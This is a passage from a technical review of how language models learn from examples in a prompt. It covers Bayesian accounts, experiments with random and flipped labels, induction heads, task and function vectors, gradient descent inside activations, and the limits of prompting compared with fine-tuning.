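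Fine-tuning can fit a task that the prior excludes, because training can in effect change the prior. Each training step raises the probability of the labels in the examples, even if the prior excluded any task that produces them. This would explain why Gemma-2 did badly from a prompt on the version of Navigate with "Yes" and "No" swapped, but much better after training. Fine-tuning still starts from the pretrained weights, so a task that the prior makes unlikely may take more training.

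Xie and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, in-context predictions become as accurate as possible with enough examples. The model must have learned its pretraining distribution exactly, and that distribution must include the prompt's task. Placing examples one after another also adds noise, because ordinary text rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Each example must provide enough evidence about the task to outweigh that noise.

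They then pretrained small networks on artificial text from five known sources, each standing in for a task. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed on prompts from five new sources, and also when pretraining had covered only one source. But two networks with the same pretraining loss reached different in-context accuracies, 81% with 12 layers and 85% with 16, so in-context accuracy depends on more than what a model has learned to predict.

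### Random labels

If examples mainly help a model identify a task it already knows, wrong labels should do limited damage, because the texts and the set of possible labels still indicate the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six models of 774 million to 175 billion weights. They used each model in two ways, to predict the label from the text and the text from the label, which made 12 set-ups. The prompts held 16 examples, and they replaced each example's label with a random one from the same task.

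Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (six for the two largest models), scores fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the set-ups. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes did more harm. Swapping the texts for sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Examples without labels or without texts helped little or not at all.

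Min and colleagues conclude that language models may not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. But some individual results differ from the averages. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

Under the Bayesian formula, when half the labels are wrong, the examples support the normal task and the flipped task equally. If the model considers only those two tasks, its prior should keep it giving normal answers. It may also consider a third task, in which labels are random and each has a probability of one half. After 16 examples, eight of them wrong, this third task fits about 3,500 times better than the normal one. An ideal learner that considers it should therefore become less sure of the normal labels as it sees more random examples.

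That is roughly what happened when Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion weights, tested every number of examples that fit in the prompt, and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Wherever ordinary prompts beat guessing, random labels almost always lowered that probability. For LLaMA-2-70B, the geometric mean of the probability fell by roughly 40% on film reviews and 55% on news topics, but by only 4% on a paraphrase task.

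The two sets of measurements are compatible. Kossen and colleagues point out that the earlier study stopped at 16 examples, mostly used smaller models and looked only at the final answers, which can stay the same even when the model assigns them a much lower probability. The claim that labels barely matter holds for most of the set-ups that Min and colleagues tested, but not for larger models with longer prompts.

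### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate the two abilities on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, giving each model ordinary prompts, prompts with random labels, and prompts with abstract labels such as 0 and 1.

With random labels, the model can only use task recognition, because the pairing of texts and labels carries no information. Abstract labels are meant to isolate task learning, because the model can't know from pretraining which symbol stands for which class. The researchers randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt, since even digits have associations (0 tends to suggest "negative").

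With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same as models got larger and prompts got longer, and even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing when given eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. The gains were larger for judging sentiment than for judging whether one text implies another.

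This "task learning" may still be recognition in the Bayesian sense, because in the formula the model uses the pairs to choose among known tasks. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to find out which symbol stands for which class, and with two classes there are two possibilities. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced form of recognition could explain their results. So the experiment shows that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but it doesn't show that they learn a new rule.

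The finding that only large models use the pairs also seems out of date. Qwen2.5-0.5B is about as small as the smallest models in that study, yet it uses the pairs, since it couldn't reliably tell doubling from adding seven without them.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples contradict the model's prior. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples per class in the prompt, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the normal labels. With every label flipped, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero.

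The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on six two-class tasks fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%, as did the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in pretraining but small ones can't.

Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of that conclusion. The models they tested, including some with 7 billion weights, partly adjusted to flipped labels. But they remained less certain than with normal labels, and the difference stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. An instruction saying that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference in long prompts. Labels without a usual meaning, such as A and B, were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than normal ones, as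 the account predicts.

The measurements disagree less than the conclusions. On two-class tasks, a score of 22.5% means that text-davinci-002 gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. Its accuracy on the normal tasks was 90.3%, so even this model hadn't switched completely. It seems that the largest models of 2023 could mostly follow flipped labels, and that many smaller ones shifted partway towards them.

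The plateau conflicts with the simple formula. In the worked example, a flipped task with a prior of 1% has over 99.9% of the weight after six examples, so the model should soon be as certain about flipped labels as about normal ones. Either later examples count for less than earlier ones, or the models only approximate the calculation.

The order of the examples causes a similar difficulty, because it makes no difference in the formula but does affect the models. When Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round, the models favoured whichever rule came last. This counts only against the simplest version of the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian learner that expected rules to change partway through a text would also favour recent examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites more general evidence from other researchers that language models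 violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example.

In a milder test on a later model, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus. The probabilities of the correct digits changed sharply at first, then settled with more examples. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities kept fluctuating. These results come from a single test question, but they suggest that consistent examples can overcome a misleading symbol in a large recent model.

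### Dividing the error into two parts

Since real models only approximate the ideal learner, it helps to know how much of their error comes from the approximation. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that for numerical predictions scored by squared error,

in-context error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the error the ideal predictor makes because the examples leave several functions possible. Suppose the total error with ten examples is 0.05, of which 0.01 is the Bayes gap. Better pretraining could remove the 0.01, but no model could remove the other 0.04 without more examples.

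They also show what determines the irreducible part. Suppose pretraining mixes T types of task, such as linear and curved functions, and the true type has prior α. After k examples,

posterior variance ≤ (unavoidable error for the true type) + c · [ ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) · e^(−Ck) ]

The unavoidable error is the smallest worst-case error any method could achieve on that type of task with k examples. The rest comes from not yet knowing the type. D and C depend on how clearly each example separates the true type from the others, and c depends on how large the functions' values can be. The factor (1 − α)/α is the prior odds against the true type, as in the worked example. It is 99 for a prior of 1% and about a million for a prior of one in a million. For a prior of zero it is infinite, and the theorem no longer applies.

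The extra error from having to identify the type of task shrinks exponentially as examples are added. A model's score with few examples may therefore mostly reflect how quickly it identifies the type, while its score with many reflects how hard that type is. In one test, a GPT-2-style network pretrained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions had an error that stayed close to the ideal. After a few examples, its error approached that of an ideal predictor told the type in advance.

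Joo and Klabjan assume that the gap between a transformer's performance and the ideal learner's never drops below some level. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks with more and longer pretraining prompts, but only for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. We can't tell from either the assumption or the proof how large the gap is in a real language model.

If test tasks come up as often as they did in pretraining, no method that learns from the same examples, including fine-tuning, can beat the ideal Bayesian predictor on average. So where fine-tuning consistently beats in-context learning, either the prompted model does worse than the ideal predictor or the test tasks were rare or absent in pretraining.

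Doubling looks like a case of falling short. Two pairs leave hardly any other simple rule, yet they weren't nearly enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Rules of an unfamiliar kind

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied tasks outside pretraining by controlling what their models were pretrained on. They trained three GPT-2 networks from scratch to predict a function's values from examples. One was trained only on linear functions, another only on quadratic functions, and the third only on functions computed by small neural networks. Each network learned new functions of its own type from a prompt with almost no error.

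When given functions of another kind, each network still fitted the kind it was pretrained on. The network pretrained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic ones as a linear model fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. Its error also jumped when the number of examples equalled the number of input variables (20), as is known to happen in linear regression. A network pretrained on all three kinds did about as well on functions of other kinds as the best of the three networks pretrained on a single kind, which suggests that it selected whichever of its pretraining kinds fitted best.

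The researchers then tested a language model, Llama-3-8B. They used a random linear rule on words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) to assign each word one of ten label words. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but much higher when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs, so that the model could look up the answer.

A GPT-2 network trained on this kind of task could do it, so the task is possible, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on one prompt's examples would have worked.

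Wang and colleagues also question whether success with abstract labels shows that a model has learned a new task. Pretraining their small networks with a wide variety of labels was enough for the networks to handle labels they had not seen before. But the networks failed when the rule behind the labels was of an unfamiliar kind, even though the right label appeared in the prompt.

Kossen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion using a task that could not have been in any pretraining data. They showed the models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. Wang and colleagues reply that pretraining may well have included other authorship problems, and Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have a general notion of the task.

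The disagreement is largely about what counts as a new task. The two writers' styles were certainly new to the models, but the models may already have been able to tell writers apart by style.

It may be better to treat novelty as a matter of degree. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive an error bound with an extra term that grows with the distance between the pretraining and test tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds that transformers pretrained on only part of a task space can generalise to the rest under some conditions. Pretraining on many similar tasks can instead lead to a specialised solution that works only for new tasks from the same part of the space.

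### Building a new task from known steps

A task with a prior of zero may still be within reach if someone can break it into steps that the model knows. Tong and colleagues analyse this case. The prompt for each step contains examples of that step alone, so the model never has to recognise the complete task. With K steps and N examples, the error is at most

Σₖ [ βₖ · e^(−αₖN) + εₖ ]

The exponential term is the risk of misidentifying step k, which shrinks as N grows. The term εₖ is how far the model still differs from the ideal predictor on that step. Because the errors add up, ten steps with a 1% error each can give a total error of up to 10%, and one unreliable step can make the whole plan fail.

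In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with LoRA on six-digit addition and then given seven-digit problems. One plan for solving them used six-digit and one-digit additions, multiplication by ten and a final combining step, with 10,000 training examples for each operation. The other plan required intermediate seven-digit additions, which the model couldn't do reliably. The probability of the right output varied less from step to step with the first plan, while the second plan did worse than asking for the answer directly.

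The experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a new task in context without help, because fine-tuning had already taught the model the steps. The analysis also takes the plan as given. But it does show that a task's absence from pretraining doesn't fully explain failure, since whether the model can do the same task can depend on how the prompt divides it.

### Whether anyone can check the prior

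The main objection to the account is that researchers can fit it to almost any result afterwards, by saying that pretraining supplied the task whenever in-context learning succeeds and didn't whenever it fails. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether a large dataset contains a given task, and Tong and colleagues say that the exact support of a pretrained language model (the set of things to which pretraining gave a probability above zero) can't be observed. The reply about authorship has this weakness, because nobody has shown that the models' pretraining text contained similar problems.

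Without such a measurement, the account settles little, as the parity task shows. Running parity is a common programming exercise, so it was probably in Gemma-2's pretraining text. Each 20-digit example favours the right rule over guessing by about a million to one, so after 300 examples any realistic prior above zero should no longer matter. Under this account, Gemma-2 must have failed either because its prior for the rule was essentially zero or for some other reason, such as being unable to carry out the rule with fixed weights.

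Defenders can point to the experiments with controlled pretraining, where researchers knew which tasks were included and in-context learning failed on the others. These experiments do test the idea, but they used small networks and artificial data, and language models learn from a far wider range of tasks. Some predictions can also be tested without knowing the prior exactly. For example, models learned normal, arbitrary and flipped labels in the expected order, although the plateau with flipped labels was unexpected.

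Pretraining text also provides some direct evidence. Min and colleagues cite Razeghi and colleagues, who found that in-context accuracy is closely related to how often the relevant terms occur in the pretraining data. But a term's frequency isn't the same as a task's prior, and frequent terms could help fine-tuning too. A stronger test would pretrain two otherwise identical language models, one without any text that demonstrates a chosen task, and then compare prompting with fine-tuning on that task in both.

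## How a model with fixed weights uses the examples

The Bayesian account describes what a model should predict from its examples, but not how it computes that prediction. Researchers studying the internals of language models have found parts that copy earlier answers and parts that turn the examples into a compact signal for the task. Others argue that the network runs a small learning procedure on the examples, much like the gradient descent used in training. These accounts imply different things about which tasks a prompt can teach.

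These explanations all concern activations, the numbers that a network recomputes for each prompt. The network processes text in a series of layers, and each token has its own list of activations in every layer. Most layers also contain several attention heads, each of which can draw on different earlier tokens.

### Copying with induction heads

Suppose a text contains "blue 7" and, much later, "blue" again. An induction head makes 7 more probable as the next token. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

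1. The earlier head adds to each token's activations a record of the token just before it. The activations of 7 now include the information that "blue" came first.
2. At the second "blue", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds a match at 7.
3. The induction head copies 7 forward, which raises its probability.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in pretraining. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that most in-context learning comes from a looser version, in which the head matches similar text as well as identical tokens. In a prompt of labelled bank queries, for example, the head might match "My card hasn't come" to "Where is my new card?" and copy that query's label.

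Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of their in-context learning ability. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the researchers rated it as medium.

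However, they measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, not its accuracy on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They switched off either induction heads or function vector heads, which carry a signal for the task, and gave the models prompts with ten examples.

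Removing induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of those heads are also function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy severely even when the strongest induction heads were kept. The loss measure showed the opposite pattern in models with more than 345 million parameters. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using one name for two measurements.

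*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three more models. Induction heads mattered more in two of them, one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly.

On some tasks, a model's accuracy depends almost entirely on copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial sequences of tokens. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much less accurate. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

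These results probably differ because the tasks differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that includes capitals, translations and opposites. The right answer in these tasks, such as "Montevideo" for the capital of Uruguay, is usually a word that the prompt doesn't contain, so copying alone can't produce it.

Copying should work best on classification, where every possible answer can appear in the prompt and similar inputs tend to have the same answer. That fits the results on Banking-77 and Clinic-150, where longer prompts kept improving accuracy and removing the examples most similar to the question lowered it. Yin and Steinhardt's prompts held only ten examples, so we can't tell from their results how much induction heads contribute in prompts with hundreds of examples.

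### Replacing the examples with a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single list of activations could stand in for all the examples. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model some examples and a dummy question, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the activations of the last arrow at a middle layer. This list of numbers is the task vector.
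3. Start again with a prompt that contains only the real question, "Corn →".
4. At the same layer, replace the arrow's activations with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish. The answer is correct if the most probable next token is "Yellow".

Because step 1 uses a dummy question, the vector can't already contain the answer to the real one. If the method works, then

prediction from S and x ≈ f(x; v(S))

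where S is the set of examples, x is the question, v(S) is the task vector, and f is the network with no examples in its prompt.

Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. On average, the task vector kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy of a full prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

| Task | LLaMA 13B, task vector | LLaMA 13B, full prompt | Pythia 2.8B, task vector | Pythia 2.8B, full prompt |
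|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | 100 | 94 | 86 | 90 |
| Previous letter (b → a) | 34 | 50 | 22 | 48 |
| Last item in a list (a, b, c → c) | 70 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Capital of a country | 84 | 86 | 70 | 76 |
| Past tense | 100 | 98 | 80 | 92 |
| Spanish to English | 76 | 88 | 76 | 82 |
| English to Spanish | 78 | 82 | 26 | 76 |
| English to French | 70 | 84 | 28 | 60 |

*Accuracy in per cent on eight of the 18 tasks, from Hendel and colleagues.*

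In Pythia 2.8B, the task vector mostly fails at translation from English. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it does nearly as well as the full prompt and better than a prompt with no examples. By that standard, Pythia 2.8B has no task vector for English to Spanish. But the model gets 76% right with the full prompt, so it must be getting something from the examples that this vector doesn't contain.

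The previous-letter task is also harder for the full prompt. In LLaMA 13B, Hendel and colleagues found "alphabet" and "preceding" among the ten words the vector promotes most strongly, although neither word was in the prompt. The model seems to identify the task but can't carry it out reliably, perhaps because text seldom lists the alphabet backwards.

They also inserted vectors that contradicted the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. For simple tasks, the later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector and hardly at all on the examples.

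### Finding the heads that carry the signal

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar signal to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers and put one head's recorded output back in, to measure how much that head alone raised the probability of the right answer. GPT-J has 448 heads, and they added up the average outputs of the ten with the largest effect:

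v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Here āᵢ is the average output of head i on the task, and the sum v is the function vector. Todd and colleagues added it to the model's activations about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. It raised Llama-2-70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%, using 100 heads. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with the vector and Llama-2-70B scored 74.2%.

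These scores cover only questions the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so 57.5% means the vector preserved a little over half of GPT-J's successes. When the prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, adding the vector brought GPT-J to 90.8%. Those prompts still show what kind of word the answer should be, which suggests that the vector alone doesn't fully convey this information.

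The vector for opposites also works in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word x, it usually means" with the opposite of x 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that the copying done by induction heads helps a network develop the more abstract function vector mechanism.

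### Whether a clearer signal means higher accuracy

If the later layers depend on a task vector, accuracy should be low on tasks where that vector is unclear. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) measured how easily the task can be identified from a model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on most tasks was higher when the task was easier to identify, and the correlation also held in other model families and sizes. Unclear task vectors might therefore explain part of the variation between tasks, but the correlation doesn't show that they cause the errors. A task that is common in pretraining could be easy to identify and have high accuracy for separate reasons.

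The model also can't necessarily use a task that researchers can read from its activations. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the task is identifiable from activations through much of the prompt, but only activations at certain key tokens restore accuracy when researchers move them to a prompt without examples. A test of task vectors can therefore fail because it takes them from the wrong tokens.

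It is still unclear how the model computes the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, inserting the vector would be a bit like giving the model a single blended example, which might not be enough when the model needs several different examples to identify the rule.

The task vector account predicts that a prompt will succeed when the model can already carry out the task and a few examples identify it. The capitals and past-tense tasks fit this prediction well, since Qwen2.5-0.5B needed only about two examples of each and gained nothing from fine-tuning. When the model can't carry out the task, as with giving the previous letter, identifying it more clearly wouldn't help much, but fine-tuning could.

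It is less clear why the same model learned doubling much better from fine-tuning than from examples in the prompt. The prompted model might be misidentifying the task or making arithmetic mistakes. Answers in doubling usually take several tokens, but Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and they say that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

### Gradient descent in the activations

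Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) give a different account in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They show that attention layers can train a small model that exists only in the activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Take a model with a single weight, y = wx, and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

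Its gradient is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − 0.1(5w − 10) = 0.5w + 1

Starting from w = 0, this produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each step halves the distance to 2, the value that training to convergence would reach. (von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so in their version a step size of 0.2 gives the same numbers.)

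An attention layer can get the same result without storing w anywhere. Attention compares the question with each example and adds up values from the examples, giving more weight to those with a higher comparison score. Let the score be the product of the two inputs, and let the value be the example's remaining error, which at the start is simply its label. For the question x = 3, the first layer adds

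0.1 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

which is what w = 1 predicts. The layer updates the examples in the same way. It subtracts the new predictions, 1 and 2, from the labels, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the calculation with these errors and adds 1.5.

| Layers | Implied w | Remaining errors | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
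| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 and 0.25 | 5.625 |
| Training to convergence | 2 | 0 and 0 | 6 |

To test whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on random linear problems with ten input variables and ten examples each. They used simplified attention without softmax, which turns comparison scores into shares that add up to 1. A trained one-layer network made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The match was weaker with standard attention.

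The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs much larger than those in training. The worked example shows why. If the examples are (10, 20) and (20, 40), the right answer is still w = 2, but a step size of 0.1 gives w = 100 after one step and −4,800 after two.

In these experiments, unlike in ordinary text, each token contained both an input and its label. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, the first layer learned to join neighbouring tokens and the second performed a step of gradient descent. An induction head's circuit also begins by joining neighbouring tokens, so the two accounts may describe partly the same mechanism.

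### Faster methods than gradient descent

Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives a similar description, in which the step size can differ between directions.

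*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes into account how fast the gradient changes. In the worked example, the gradient 5w − 10 rises by 5 when w rises by 1. Dividing the gradient by 5 instead of multiplying it by 0.1 gives w = 2 in one step. So transformers trained on regression seem to learn from their prompts, but plain gradient descent describes the deeper ones poorly.

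### Evidence from a language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results show only what a transformer can do. The small networks trained only on lists of regression examples, while language models train on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues also calculate that the hand-built solution would need some matrices in LLaMA-7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones have far fewer. The objection about zeros is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match, so the individual matrices could contain far fewer zeros.

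The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues found that reordering eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt changed its predictions more than reordering the examples did for fine-tuning methods that can be sensitive to order. In-context learning in this model therefore can't be exactly ordinary gradient descent, though it could be a rough version that gives some positions more influence.

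Shen and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, by either putting one to eight examples from four classification datasets in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuning the model on them for 200 epochs. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. The prompted model was usually more accurate. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model got only 36% right on RTE, well below chance. The researchers accepted any token as the model's answer, so many of the wrong answers were probably not valid labels.

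These results are good evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B doesn't work the same way as fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence about the claim by von Oswald and colleagues, which is about a small model inside the activations. Nobody knows where such a model would be in LLaMA-7B, so Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning one part of a single layer as a substitute, but they acknowledge they couldn't test every possible part.

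If language models learn this way, they should succeed when a simple function of their internal representations fits the examples. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a random linear rule, which is close to an ideal case, and the model did little better than guessing. This is evidence against the account, but the prompt may have held too few examples for any linear method to find the rule, since each word's embedding in this model has 4,096 numbers.

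Even if the account were right, it wouldn't imply that prompting matches fine-tuning, because the implicit model can only use the representations that the fixed weights provide, whereas fine-tuning can change them.

### The variety of pretraining tasks

Whether a network recognises stored tasks or learns new ones depends partly on how many different tasks its pretraining data contained. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of linear rules in the training data while keeping the total amount of data the same. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like an ideal Bayesian predictor limited to those rules, and it couldn't solve new ones. It became able to solve new rules once the training data contained enough different ones. In a smaller network, this change came at roughly 2,900 rules.

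The new rules had a prior probability of zero, so the networks that solved them must have departed from exact Bayesian inference. This departure improved their performance on new tasks.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the parts of the network responsible for each behaviour. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain counts as one task and has its own table of these probabilities for ten symbols.

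The sequence *a b a c a b a*, in which *b* and *c* are always followed by *a*, shows the difference. A network that generalises counts the symbols that followed *a* earlier, *b* twice and *c* once, and gives *b* a probability of 67%. Another network has memorised two chains, one in which *b* follows *a* 90% of the time and one in which it does so 10% of the time. The sequence is nine times as likely under the first chain, so the network gives that chain 90% of the weight and predicts *b* with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

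If the sequence came from the 90% chain, the memorising network's prediction is closer to the true probability after the same few symbols. But if it came from a new chain in which the probability of b after a is 50%, this network would mostly predict a probability near 10% or 90%, however long the sequence became.

In the networks that generalised, an induction head did the counting. The memorising networks used what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, which turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. A later part of the network uses the average to retrieve the right table of probabilities. The average works as a task vector. When the researchers replaced it with the average from another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

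The number of chains determined which mechanism won:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, they generalised first but memorised the chains if training went on long enough.
- Above about 7,000, they should keep generalising indefinitely. This upper figure is an extrapolation.

The lower threshold seems to depend on whether the network memorises the chains before the induction head forms. More chains take longer to memorise, while the induction head takes about the same time to form. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's training, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* had already explained the switch by learning speeds, while other researchers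 attributed it to limited memory. Gibson and colleagues think limited memory sets the upper threshold, because the network can't store and retrieve that many tables.

Task vectors can also work for tasks the model hasn't memorised. A simplified network without an induction head could handle new chains if it trained on enough chains and its vector could hold about 100 numbers, as many as a full table. The vector can then carry the rule itself instead of pointing to a stored one.

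Gibson and colleagues published this work in Physical Review X in November 2026. They didn't test any large language models, and the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 come from one small network and one type of task. The effect of variety may be more general. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers, and found that the variety of the training examples affected both in very similar ways.

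This suggests that language models pretrained on many variants of a task should learn new variants more easily from a prompt. Like the prior, this prediction is hard to test without knowing what the pretraining text contains.

One model may also use several of these mechanisms. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms and suggests that general claims about it may not hold in every setting. For example, a language model might copy labels on Banking-77 but use a task vector to name capitals. Adding hundreds of examples would then help with the first task but barely with the second.

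## What a prompt cannot make a fixed model do, and what training adds

A model with fixed weights may be unable to follow some rules, whatever its prompt contains. It may also fail to use information in the prompt's examples that it could have used. Theorists have mostly studied the first possibility. Researchers test for the second by training a model briefly on the examples in its prompt and checking whether its accuracy rises.

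### How added tokens affect one attention layer

An attention head uses its query and key matrices to score the tokens and its value matrix to compute their values. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds up the values in those proportions. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives the effect of putting extra tokens before a question without changing these matrices.

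Let sᵢⱼ be the score that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ the value of token j. Without added tokens, the share of token j and the output at token i are

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An added token with value v₀ puts one more term in the denominator. If its own share is aᵢ, the other shares and the output become

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = aᵢ v₀ + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

All the original shares shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. Suppose a head gives two tokens 80% and 20% of its attention, and their values are 10 and 20. The output is 12. Adding a token that takes half the attention and has a value of 24 raises the output to 18, but the original tokens' shares, now 40% and 10%, are still in a ratio of four to one. Fine-tuning could also reach 18, by changing the scores so that the two original shares swap. On another input, where the original values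 were 50 and 20, swapping the shares would give 26, while the added token would give 34.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small transformer they had trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Its single attention head attends to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning got the model to sort in descending order by making the head attend to the largest first. With prefix-tuning, which only adds trained vectors, the head kept attending to the zeros and the output wasn't sorted at all. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so no text prompt could have done better.

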